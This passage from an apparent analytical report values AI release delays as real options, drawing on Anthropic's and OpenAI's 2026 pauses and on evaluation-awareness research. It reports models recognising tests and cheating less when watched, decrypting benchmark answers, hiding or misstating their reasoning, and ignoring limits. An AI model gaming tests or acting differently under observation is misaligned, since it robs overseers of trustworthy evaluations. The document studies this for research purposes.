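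The cost to OpenAI is also hard to isolate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. Growth therefore stopped at about the time of the cancellation, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) mentions aggressive price cuts, which could also have held revenue down, and reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed.

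### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In his second essay, on November 30, he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and limited its own staff's use of one model.

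Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The pause in general releases would last until Anthropic had better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. The limits on internal use gave the company time to continue testing and strengthen its monitoring.

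News reports sometimes confused the two pauses. Johnson applied the six weeks to the release of a model, but in the essay they apply only to pretraining. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covered the pause in releases, which has no fixed length. The difference matters for valuing the delay because Anthropic could use the six weeks before training to build better safeguards, but not to learn about the model it was postponing.

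*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These efforts are better evidence than the delay itself that the time had a purpose, because a postponement without extra safety work would not have improved safety.

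Anthropic's rivals kept developing their models. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI helping to improve itself. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

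Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the same six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company can make up most of the lost time later. Losing so little progress was an advantage if Anthropic wanted to secure the weights before they existed, but the delay achieved very little if the aim was to give the rest of the world more time.

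Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude models. On that assumption, the six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

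Outsiders can't easily check whether a training delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on an internet forum, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and could spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic is easier to check than most companies because it has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's, but what outsiders can learn still depends on what those evaluators can see and publish.

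### The price of six weeks

Anthropic's published revenue allows a rough estimate of the cost. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives $16.95 billion for the three months to September, which is about $184 million a day, or $7.7 billion in six weeks.

The delay does not cost Anthropic all of this, because its existing models stay on sale. It loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in. The estimate below rests on four assumptions:

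- The model reaches customers exactly six weeks later than it would have.
- Revenue from the existing models stays at the July–September rate.
- Sales missed during those six weeks never return.
- No customers leave for good.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Revenue lost in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion |
| 25% | $1.9 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion |

The top figure would require a remarkable model. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, but The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the growth to the company's products for businesses as well as to demand for its newer models. A figure between $0.4 billion and $1.9 billion seems more reasonable, although nobody outside Anthropic has the data to confirm it.

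The loss of profit would be smaller than the loss of revenue, because Anthropic would have to pay for the computing that the extra customers used, which is a large expense. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had returned to an operating loss. The real cost could be close to zero. General releases were already on hold until the classifiers improved, and if they would still have been on hold when the next model was ready, starting its training earlier would have gained nothing.

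The cost could be much higher if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed there. Revenue may also be far above the September rate by the time the new model is ready, which would raise every figure in the table.

Suppose the new model would have added 10 percent to revenue, and the security work lowers the chance that somebody steals the weights by one percentage point. Ignoring any other benefit, the delay pays for itself if a theft would cost Anthropic more than about $77 billion, roughly 5 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking before it sold shares to the public. If the work lowers the chance by five points, the threshold falls to about $15 billion. These figures don't include harm to other people.

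Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The essay announcing the delay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, so the rise doesn't show how investors valued the delay alone.

Anthropic disclosed its training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Cities short of money refinanced their bonds too early, but a company that has just sold shares is not short of money, so this case is weak evidence of how a developer under financial pressure would act.

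### Models that staff think nobody can release

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release some of their unreleased models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, but others were unconvinced and said the companies should stop training new models.

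The sources were anonymous and the companies employ thousands of people, so the report is good evidence that the debate exists but not of how many employees hold each view. In response to the report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

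If the pessimists are right, further delay has no value as an option. When a model can deceive its testers, the developer may have no test good enough to justify releasing it, and another quarter of the same testing would not help. The developer could still use the time to invent better tests or safeguards, but that research might never succeed.

A model kept inside the company can still be valuable. Mills describes a proposal that companies never release their best models directly, but sell products built with them in science, mathematics and other fields. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The risks of internal use would remain.

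### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models early and in small steps. In a 2025 statement on safety, it attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AI would arrive in one sudden leap. In that case, developers would have to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI had since come to expect continuous progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives the public and governments time to adapt to each model before a stronger one appears.

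This is Gans's argument about learning by doing, and the case of the flattering ChatGPT supports it. The argument is weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, since the first evidence from users might be a successful attack.

Gradual release also depends on small steps, and each model a developer withholds makes the next step bigger. Mills's sources said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. If a developer skips two generations and releases the third, the public gets all the changes at once. Delay can therefore make the eventual release more dangerous, a risk that the release example doesn't include.

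Amodei calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because AI will bring great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes that safe development is possible. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or is forced into a decision in ways that are hard to see from outside.

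### Options, obligations and rivals

None of these waits was clearly one that a company's own policy had forced on it.

| Case | Length of the wait | Main purpose | Did company policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost nine months | Watching for misuse | No, OpenAI had no such policy |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 25 days after the second postponement | Testing | Policy required tests, but OpenAI chose to delay |
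| Claude Mythos Preview | No end date | Preparing defenders | No, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Avoiding known faults | Probably not |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | No, Anthropic raised its own standard |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds on dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Those thresholds don't measure the reported faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, which were failures to respect limits and to report honestly. OpenAI may have applied one of its newer requirements instead.

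The framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must still be stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's policy has moved further from a fixed obligation. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still plans to delay a dangerous model if it believes it has a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop alone when rivals are close behind.

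Both companies have made their restraint depend on what their rivals do. If a careless rival catches up, OpenAI may no longer be required to wait, and Anthropic's plan to delay may lapse. The commitments are therefore weakest when the companies are under the most pressure to release. OpenAI's exception has more conditions, but each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met.

A company that can rewrite its policy also has a kind of option. It can break or change a public commitment, as Anthropic did with its 2023 promise after less than three years, if it is willing to lose some trust among customers, staff and regulators.

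Amodei's proposed law would take the choice away from the developer. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and outside testers would examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period is a shorter version of this.

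Amodei considers two ways the government could slow AI development more broadly. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training and deploying more capable models until their safeguards improve. He is open to both but prefers the second, because a company could end its pause by making its technology safer. In the release example, such a pause would reward the developer for learning and repairing, while a fixed limit on computing would make it wait equally long whatever it did. He suggests a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

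Lifland prefers limits on computing. He agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects bitter arguments over each decision because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. He estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, and he would like a longer waiting period.

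OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested an approach between law and voluntary restraint. Under his proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures in response, but thinks text prediction has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

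Under such a scheme a developer would give up its choice of when to wait in exchange for some assurance that its rivals had done the same. This can benefit even a developer that judges its own models well, because much of the disadvantage of waiting comes from the risk that a rival won't. The assurance would be weak if each company could suspend the limit when it thought another had broken it.

### The missing comparisons

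Nobody knows what would have happened in any of these cases if the developers had not waited. OpenAI found no strong evidence that people had misused GPT-2. This could be because the model was harmless or because the staged release gave people time to prepare. The closest thing to a control is the replication in August, which made a full-sized model publicly available more than two months before OpenAI published its own. No disaster followed. This suggests that the last part of the wait prevented little harm, though far fewer people may have known about the copy than the original.

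The published cases are also a biased sample. A developer has good reasons to announce a delay that makes it look responsible or its model sound powerful. It has less reason to mention a delay caused by a failed training run or a shortage of computing power, or one that it cut short because a rival was about to release. The most informative missing cases are those in which a developer considered waiting but released the model anyway, because only those cases would show why it decided against waiting.

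Amodei's proposed risk assessments could supply some of these cases if companies had to record every decision, including decisions to go ahead. Each record would need to include the estimated chance of a flaw, what a further review might find and the expected cost of delay. Auditors could then compare the estimates with what happened after release, much as Ang and his colleagues did with the cities' bonds.

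## Where capability data depart from interest-rate paths

The bond calculation relied on six conditions: an observed state, traded prices, a process the holder does not influence, moves of roughly known size, payoffs set by contract, and a fixed life. Measurements of AI systems from 2025 and 2026 suggest a model release fully meets none of them. In the release example, some of these failures reverse the decision to wait, while others hardly affect it.

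### A state inferred from tests

A developer has to infer from tests what its model can do and whether it is safe, whereas a bond issuer can look up the one-year interest rate.

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that it is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement. METR times people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would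 raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of ten hours might then have a true horizon of four hours or 23 hours.

A model can also score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran a web-search benchmark on Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

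Models' ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem for safety tests, because a flawed model might behave well only during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would have rated the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer were best at telling the two apart.

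The evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same after stating that they are being tested. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

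Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in 34 percent of test runs if it doesn't recognise the test and in 7 percent if it does, while a sound model never misbehaves. If the developer's review consists of a single run, waiting is worth 52.4 when the flawed model doesn't recognise the test. When it does, waiting is worth 40.0, the same as releasing now. With ten independent runs, a flawed model that recognises the test has a 52 percent chance of misbehaving at least once, which raises the value of waiting to 60.5. If it never misbehaved under test, waiting would be worth no more than releasing now.

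Ten runs of the same test may reveal less than ten independent results, so a developer would learn more from ten different tests. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at one software task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent.

A developer that overrates its test can do much worse. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.3, so the model is too dangerous to release today, and the developer believes its test is perfect although it catches only 7 percent of flaws. The developer expects waiting to be worth 64.4 but will lose 63.9 on average, because it will believe almost every flawed model is safe and release it.

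Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, moved its score substantially up or down. If a test catches half of flaws, such false alarms reverse the decision to wait only when more than about 24 percent of sound models fail it.

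Some evaluators have concluded that they can't give a detection rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test seemed to shape a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A developer would need that estimate to adjust its detection rate.

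### No price for a flaw

Traders can price a call by copying its payoff with other bonds, but no traded asset pays out when a particular model is flawed. Shares in a developer are not a substitute, because their price also reflects sales, rivals and interest rates, and shareholders don't bear all of the harm.

Without a market price, the 0.1 chance of a flaw is only an opinion. Changing it greatly changes the value of waiting but often leaves the decision the same. With the perfect test, the advantage of waiting is positive whenever the chance is above 1.6 percent. It is 17.4 at 5 percent and 73.6 at 20 percent, so two colleagues with those estimates would both choose to wait. With the test that catches half of flaws, they would also agree as long as both their estimates were between 2.9 and 28.6 percent.

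A bond trader needs the exact value, because an error of 0.26 is a loss on the trade. A developer only has to choose between releasing and waiting, so it can tolerate much larger errors unless its estimate is near one of those limits.

### A developer that changes its own odds

AI developers now use their models to build the next ones, whereas one company's decision to call a bond doesn't move interest rates. METR examined this from inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses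 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but that a shortage of computing power could still weaken the second. A developer that holds a model back while its staff use it may therefore develop that model's replacement sooner. The cost of delay then depends on what the developer does during the delay, so an analyst can't fix the 8 percent before working out the decision.

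Developers also change the state when they respond to test results. Suppose that a test catches half of flaws and the developer retrains every model that fails. The retraining removes half of the flaws it is aimed at, but in the other half of cases it only teaches the model to pass. If the developer then releases every model, waiting is worth

0.92 × (65 + 0.025 × 100 − 0.025 × 500) = 50.6

This is better than releasing now but worse than withholding the models that fail, which is worth 59.8 to the developer. Retraining is worth more than withholding only if it removes at least five flaws in six. If it removes fewer than about 12 percent of flaws, the developer would have done better to release the model immediately without a review.

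An analyst can allow for all of this by giving each action its own branches in the lattice, with different odds. The calculation is longer when the third condition fails, but still possible. The hard part is estimating the odds, because a retrained model that passes looks the same whether the flaw is gone or hidden.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

An analyst can use past interest rates to estimate how far rates are likely to move in a year. Past AI progress has been a poor guide to how fast capabilities change. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

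OpenAI's data contain a sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 of the company's models predicted text from its codebase. A standard measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An estimate of future moves based on data from 2022 to 2025 would have been too low by a factor of about seven.

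Forecasters have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, predicted a score of 85 percent on a test of software repairs by the summer of 2025, but the best models had reached only about 75 percent, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, are more informative because she gave a range and then revised it. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

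| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, software repair score, summer 2025 | 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| Cotra, time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, the same | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours in November |

Her original forecast was closer than the correction. METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks and only for public models, so the comparison is rough. But the range of forecasts is wide even from an accurate starting point. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours a year later, and one of 3.6 months gives about 50.

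The measurements are getting less precise. METR's estimate for the 12-hour model had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian think the method will be difficult to extend beyond tasks of about 30 hours, a length the best public models have almost reached.

Even a precisely measured horizon would differ from an interest rate. On a debt of 100, each extra percentage point costs 1 a year, whatever the starting rate. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports him. In their data, tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so lengthening a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

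The choice of capability measure can matter more than the measure's precision. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's newer tasks include some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work, all at an 80 percent success rate. The projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the measured ones.

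The trend in METR's data describes the past fairly well. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But the developer's next model may depart from the trend, and a surprisingly capable model may also be better at recognising tests.

The release example shows why that combination is dangerous. Let j be the chance that the new model has made an unexpected leap. If it has, the chance of a flaw is 50 percent instead of 10, and the test that usually catches half of flaws catches none. Waiting is then worth

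0.92 × (65 − 265j)

With j at 10 percent, waiting is worth 35.4 and releasing now is worth 16, so the developer should still wait. Once j exceeds about 25 percent, even a model that passes the test is too dangerous to release. If the test still caught half of flaws after a leap, this limit would rise to about 46 percent, though a developer certain of a leap would still withhold the model. An analyst who varied the chance of a flaw and the detection rate separately could underestimate the harm from both worsening together.

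### Losses without a contract

The issuer of the three-year bond knows that calling it will cost 100. The harm from a flawed model has no agreed price, so the 500 in the release example is an assumption.

Even a large error in the estimated loss may not change the decision. With the test that catches half of flaws, waiting is best for any loss between 133 and 1,800. Below that range, the developer should release now, and above it, even a model that passes is too dangerous to release. With the perfect test, waiting is best for any loss above 72.

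Rare and extreme losses are harder to handle. Suppose most flawed releases cause a loss of 500, but a few cause a loss of 1,000,000. If more than about one flawed release in 770 causes the larger loss, the average loss exceeds 1,800 and the developer should withhold the model even after it passes. No one could tell a rate of one in 770 from one in 2,000 using records of past releases, so this decision would depend on a guess about an event that has never happened.

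In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan sets no limit on the loss from an unsafe system because the harm could extend to everyone. If the average loss is unlimited, the best decision in the lattice is never to release, for any model and any imperfect test. A developer can get a different result only by capping the loss, and the choice of cap may determine the decision before anyone runs a test.

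### How long a lead lasts

Backward induction starts from an end date, and a model, unlike the three-year bond, doesn't have one. This difference need not matter much. In the earlier lattice, the developer's best plan was to stop after two reviews, whether it was allowed up to four or up to eight.

How fast the model loses value matters much more. The 8 percent a quarter assumed so far fits three years of sales, but if a model earns money mainly by being ahead, its useful life is only as long as its developer's lead. Amodei estimates that a leading American company is rarely more than a few months ahead of the others, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so 6 to 12 months is also a reasonable estimate of the lead over models that anyone can download.

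*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) hints that some gaps close faster. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. This is only one trait, and customers don't pay for it.

Under Damodaran's rule for patents, each year of delay costs 1/n of the value when n years remain. Here, n is the number of years left in the developer's lead. Releasing now is worth 40 in every row.

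| Lead | Value lost in a quarter | Waiting for a perfect test | Waiting for a test that catches half of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8% | 82.8 | 59.8 |
| 12 months | 25% | 67.5 | 48.8 |
| 6 months | 50% | 45 | 32.5 |
| 3 months | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The developer should wait for the perfect test if its lead is longer than about 5.4 months, and for the weaker test if its lead is longer than about 7.8 months. Current leads over open-weight models are close to both thresholds, and leads over American rivals are often shorter than both.

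The table is too pessimistic in assuming that a model becomes worthless when a rival catches up, because companies keep selling models that have close competitors. If only half of the value depends on being ahead, a developer with a six-month lead loses 25 percent of the model's value for each quarter it waits, and both tests are worth waiting for. To apply this condition, a developer needs to know how much revenue it lost the last time a rival matched one of its models.

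Faster progress also makes a given lead more valuable while it lasts. A model six months ahead has a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as its rival's if time horizons double every seven months, and about 3.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months.

### Adding jumps

The usual repair for moves of unknown size is to let the value jump. Robert Merton introduced jumps into option pricing in 1976 to represent rare events that suddenly change the price of a share. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the idea to a company that is developing artificial general intelligence and has to decide when to launch it. The profit it could earn changes only when there is a breakthrough or a backlash, such as a new technique or a strict regulation. Its average growth is

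growth = jumps per year × (chance of a breakthrough × its average size − chance of a backlash × its average size)

Suppose there are two jumps a year. Seven in ten are breakthroughs, with an average gain of 20 percent, and the rest are backlashes, with an average loss of 30 percent. Growth is then 2 × (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30), or 10 percent a year. If the average loss were 50 percent, growth would be negative and the expected time until launch would be infinite.

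As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the company launches when its profit reaches a threshold. Gries and Naudé asked whether more frequent or larger jumps would bring the launch forward, and found the effect "generally ambiguous". If breakthroughs outweigh backlashes by enough, the company launches earlier, possibly with a prototype that still has safety problems.

The model is more realistic than one with a smooth path, but the developer has to supply the frequency and size of the jumps. Gries and Naudé's history of AI has only a handful of jumps in about seventy years, which is far too few to estimate an average. They include a critical British report in 1973, the collapse of the market for expert systems in the late 1980s and the advances in deep learning from 2006.

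A jump can be hard to identify even afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress and found that the data fitted quite well with one jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation. The two accounts have different implications for the next model, because a one-time jump need not happen again.

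### Doubts about the test itself

The lattice of beliefs in the release example partly meets the first condition, because the developer knows its own belief even when it can't see the flaw. The belief also stays between 0 and 100 percent, however surprising the test result.

That lattice still assumed that the quality of the test was known. Suppose instead that the developer thinks its test is equally likely to catch 90 percent or 10 percent of flaws. The average is 50 percent, so a single review is still worth 59.8.

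Doubt about the test removes the case for a second review, but not for a first. If the developer knows that the test catches half of the remaining flaws each time, two reviews are worth 65.6. If the test might be a poor one, they are worth only 58.8, and the developer should stop after the first. A flaw that survives the first review has probably survived because the test is poor, and a poor test will probably miss it again.

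### Joining opinions to market prices

In *Valuing Risky Projects* (1995), James Smith and Robert Nau proposed dividing a project's risks into two groups. For risks that markets price, such as the oil price, the analyst uses risk-neutral probabilities. For private risks, such as whether a well contains oil, the analyst uses the company's own probabilities and attitude to risk. The analyst can then value the project by backward induction as usual.

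For example, suppose traded shares closely follow the revenue from AI models. They cost 100 today and will be worth either 130 or 80 in a quarter. Ignoring interest, the risk-neutral probability of a rise is 40 percent, because 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 80 is 100. The developer puts the chance of a rise at 60 percent. If it used that figure, it would value waiting for the perfect test at 91.1 instead of 82.8. The extra 8.3 is a reward for bearing market risk, which the developer could get by buying the shares, whether or not it delays the model. The 10 percent chance of a flaw remains the developer's own estimate.

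The developer must also state how much risk it can bear. Suppose it would only just accept an even chance of winning 500 or losing 250. Under a standard formula for such preferences, releasing now is equivalent to a certain loss of 4.3, although the average outcome is a gain of 40. Waiting for the perfect test is equivalent to a certain gain of 82.0. The advantage of waiting, over never releasing, is then 82.0 instead of 42.8.

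Smith and Nau's approach best suits a release decision because it doesn't require a market where the risk of a flaw is traded. However, it doesn't improve the estimate of a flaw, and it measures the project's value to its owner, so an analyst has to account for harm to other people separately.

### The project as its own traded asset

Tom Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov's *Real Options* (2001) offered managers a simpler method. Managers estimate what the project would be worth without any flexibility and treat that estimate as the price of a traded asset. They combine all the uncertainties into one volatility and build an ordinary lattice around the estimate. Copeland and Antikarov defended this method by arguing that nothing is more closely correlated with a project than the project itself.

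Adam Borison (2005), in *Real Options Analysis*, objected that the starting value is a subjective estimate, so no one can trade at it and nothing forces it towards a market price. He also saw no reason for a manager's estimates to follow the random path that finance theory derives for traded prices. He preferred Smith and Nau's approach.

The release example supports Borison. Without flexibility, the release is worth 40. A standard lattice multiplies this value by a positive factor at each step, for example to 60 or 26.7, so releasing is profitable at every node and waiting is worth only 36.8. Immediate release is therefore optimal in the lattice at any volatility, even though a perfect test would make waiting worth 82.8. The analyst could instead treat the average gain of 90 as the asset and the average harm of 50 as the cost of launching. Waiting can then have value if the volatility is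 high enough, but this version still omits what the developer is waiting to learn, because the harm is the same whether or not the model is flawed.

### A range of probabilities

A developer may be unable to assign a single probability to a flaw. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007), Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki model an investor who considers a set of probabilities and judges each choice by the one that gives the worst expected result. They found that a wider set lowers the value of an investment opportunity, whereas greater ordinary risk raises it.

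Suppose the developer can say only that the chance of a flaw is between 5 and 20 percent. In the worst case, releasing now loses 20, while waiting for the perfect test gains 73.6, down from 82.8 when the chance was known to be 10 percent. But the advantage of waiting over acting immediately rises from 42.8 to 73.6, because an immediate release no longer looks acceptable. With a test that catches half of flaws, waiting is still worth 27.6.

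If the developer is equally unsure of the test, and thinks it may catch as few as 7 percent of flaws, waiting loses 12.0 in the worst case and withholding the model is better. This rule is very sensitive to the most pessimistic numbers the developer allows. It suits decisions whose worst outcome would be irreversible, but a developer that can't rule out any possibility will never release a model.

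### Projects that never fail

Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, raised the more basic objection that a company may never abandon an open-ended project. The holder of an option on a share lets it expire on a fixed date if the price is too low. Managers of an open-ended project can respond to a setback by changing the technical approach or looking for another market. Each change may be sensible, but the project never clearly fails. The right to abandon it is worth less when managers have more freedom to redefine it. Adner and Levinthal therefore want to reserve the term real option for projects with limits that managers set in advance.

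A developer whose model fails a review can retrain the model, restrict it to some customers, or decide that the test was unfair. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that the test may indeed be unfair. If no result would stop the release, the review only postpones it and is worth 36.8.

*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (Rita McGrath, Walter Ferrier and Aubrey Mendelow, 2004) replied that Adner and Levinthal drew the boundary too narrowly. Thinking in terms of options can help explain why some companies discover and drop opportunities better than others. Another reply, by Bruce Kogut and Nalin Kulatilaka, stressed the theory's roots in market pricing. That emphasis would exclude most of the value of a model release, which has no market price.

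OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that developers can stop, although the company already had a similar model on sale and gave up relatively little. A review can be useful even if the developer doesn't act on every failed test. With a test that catches half of flaws, waiting is better than releasing now if the developer acts on more than about 14 percent of failed tests. A developer whose model has a 30 percent chance of a flaw needs to be much stricter. Even with a perfect test, it has to withhold more than 53 percent of the models that fail, or it would do better never to release any.
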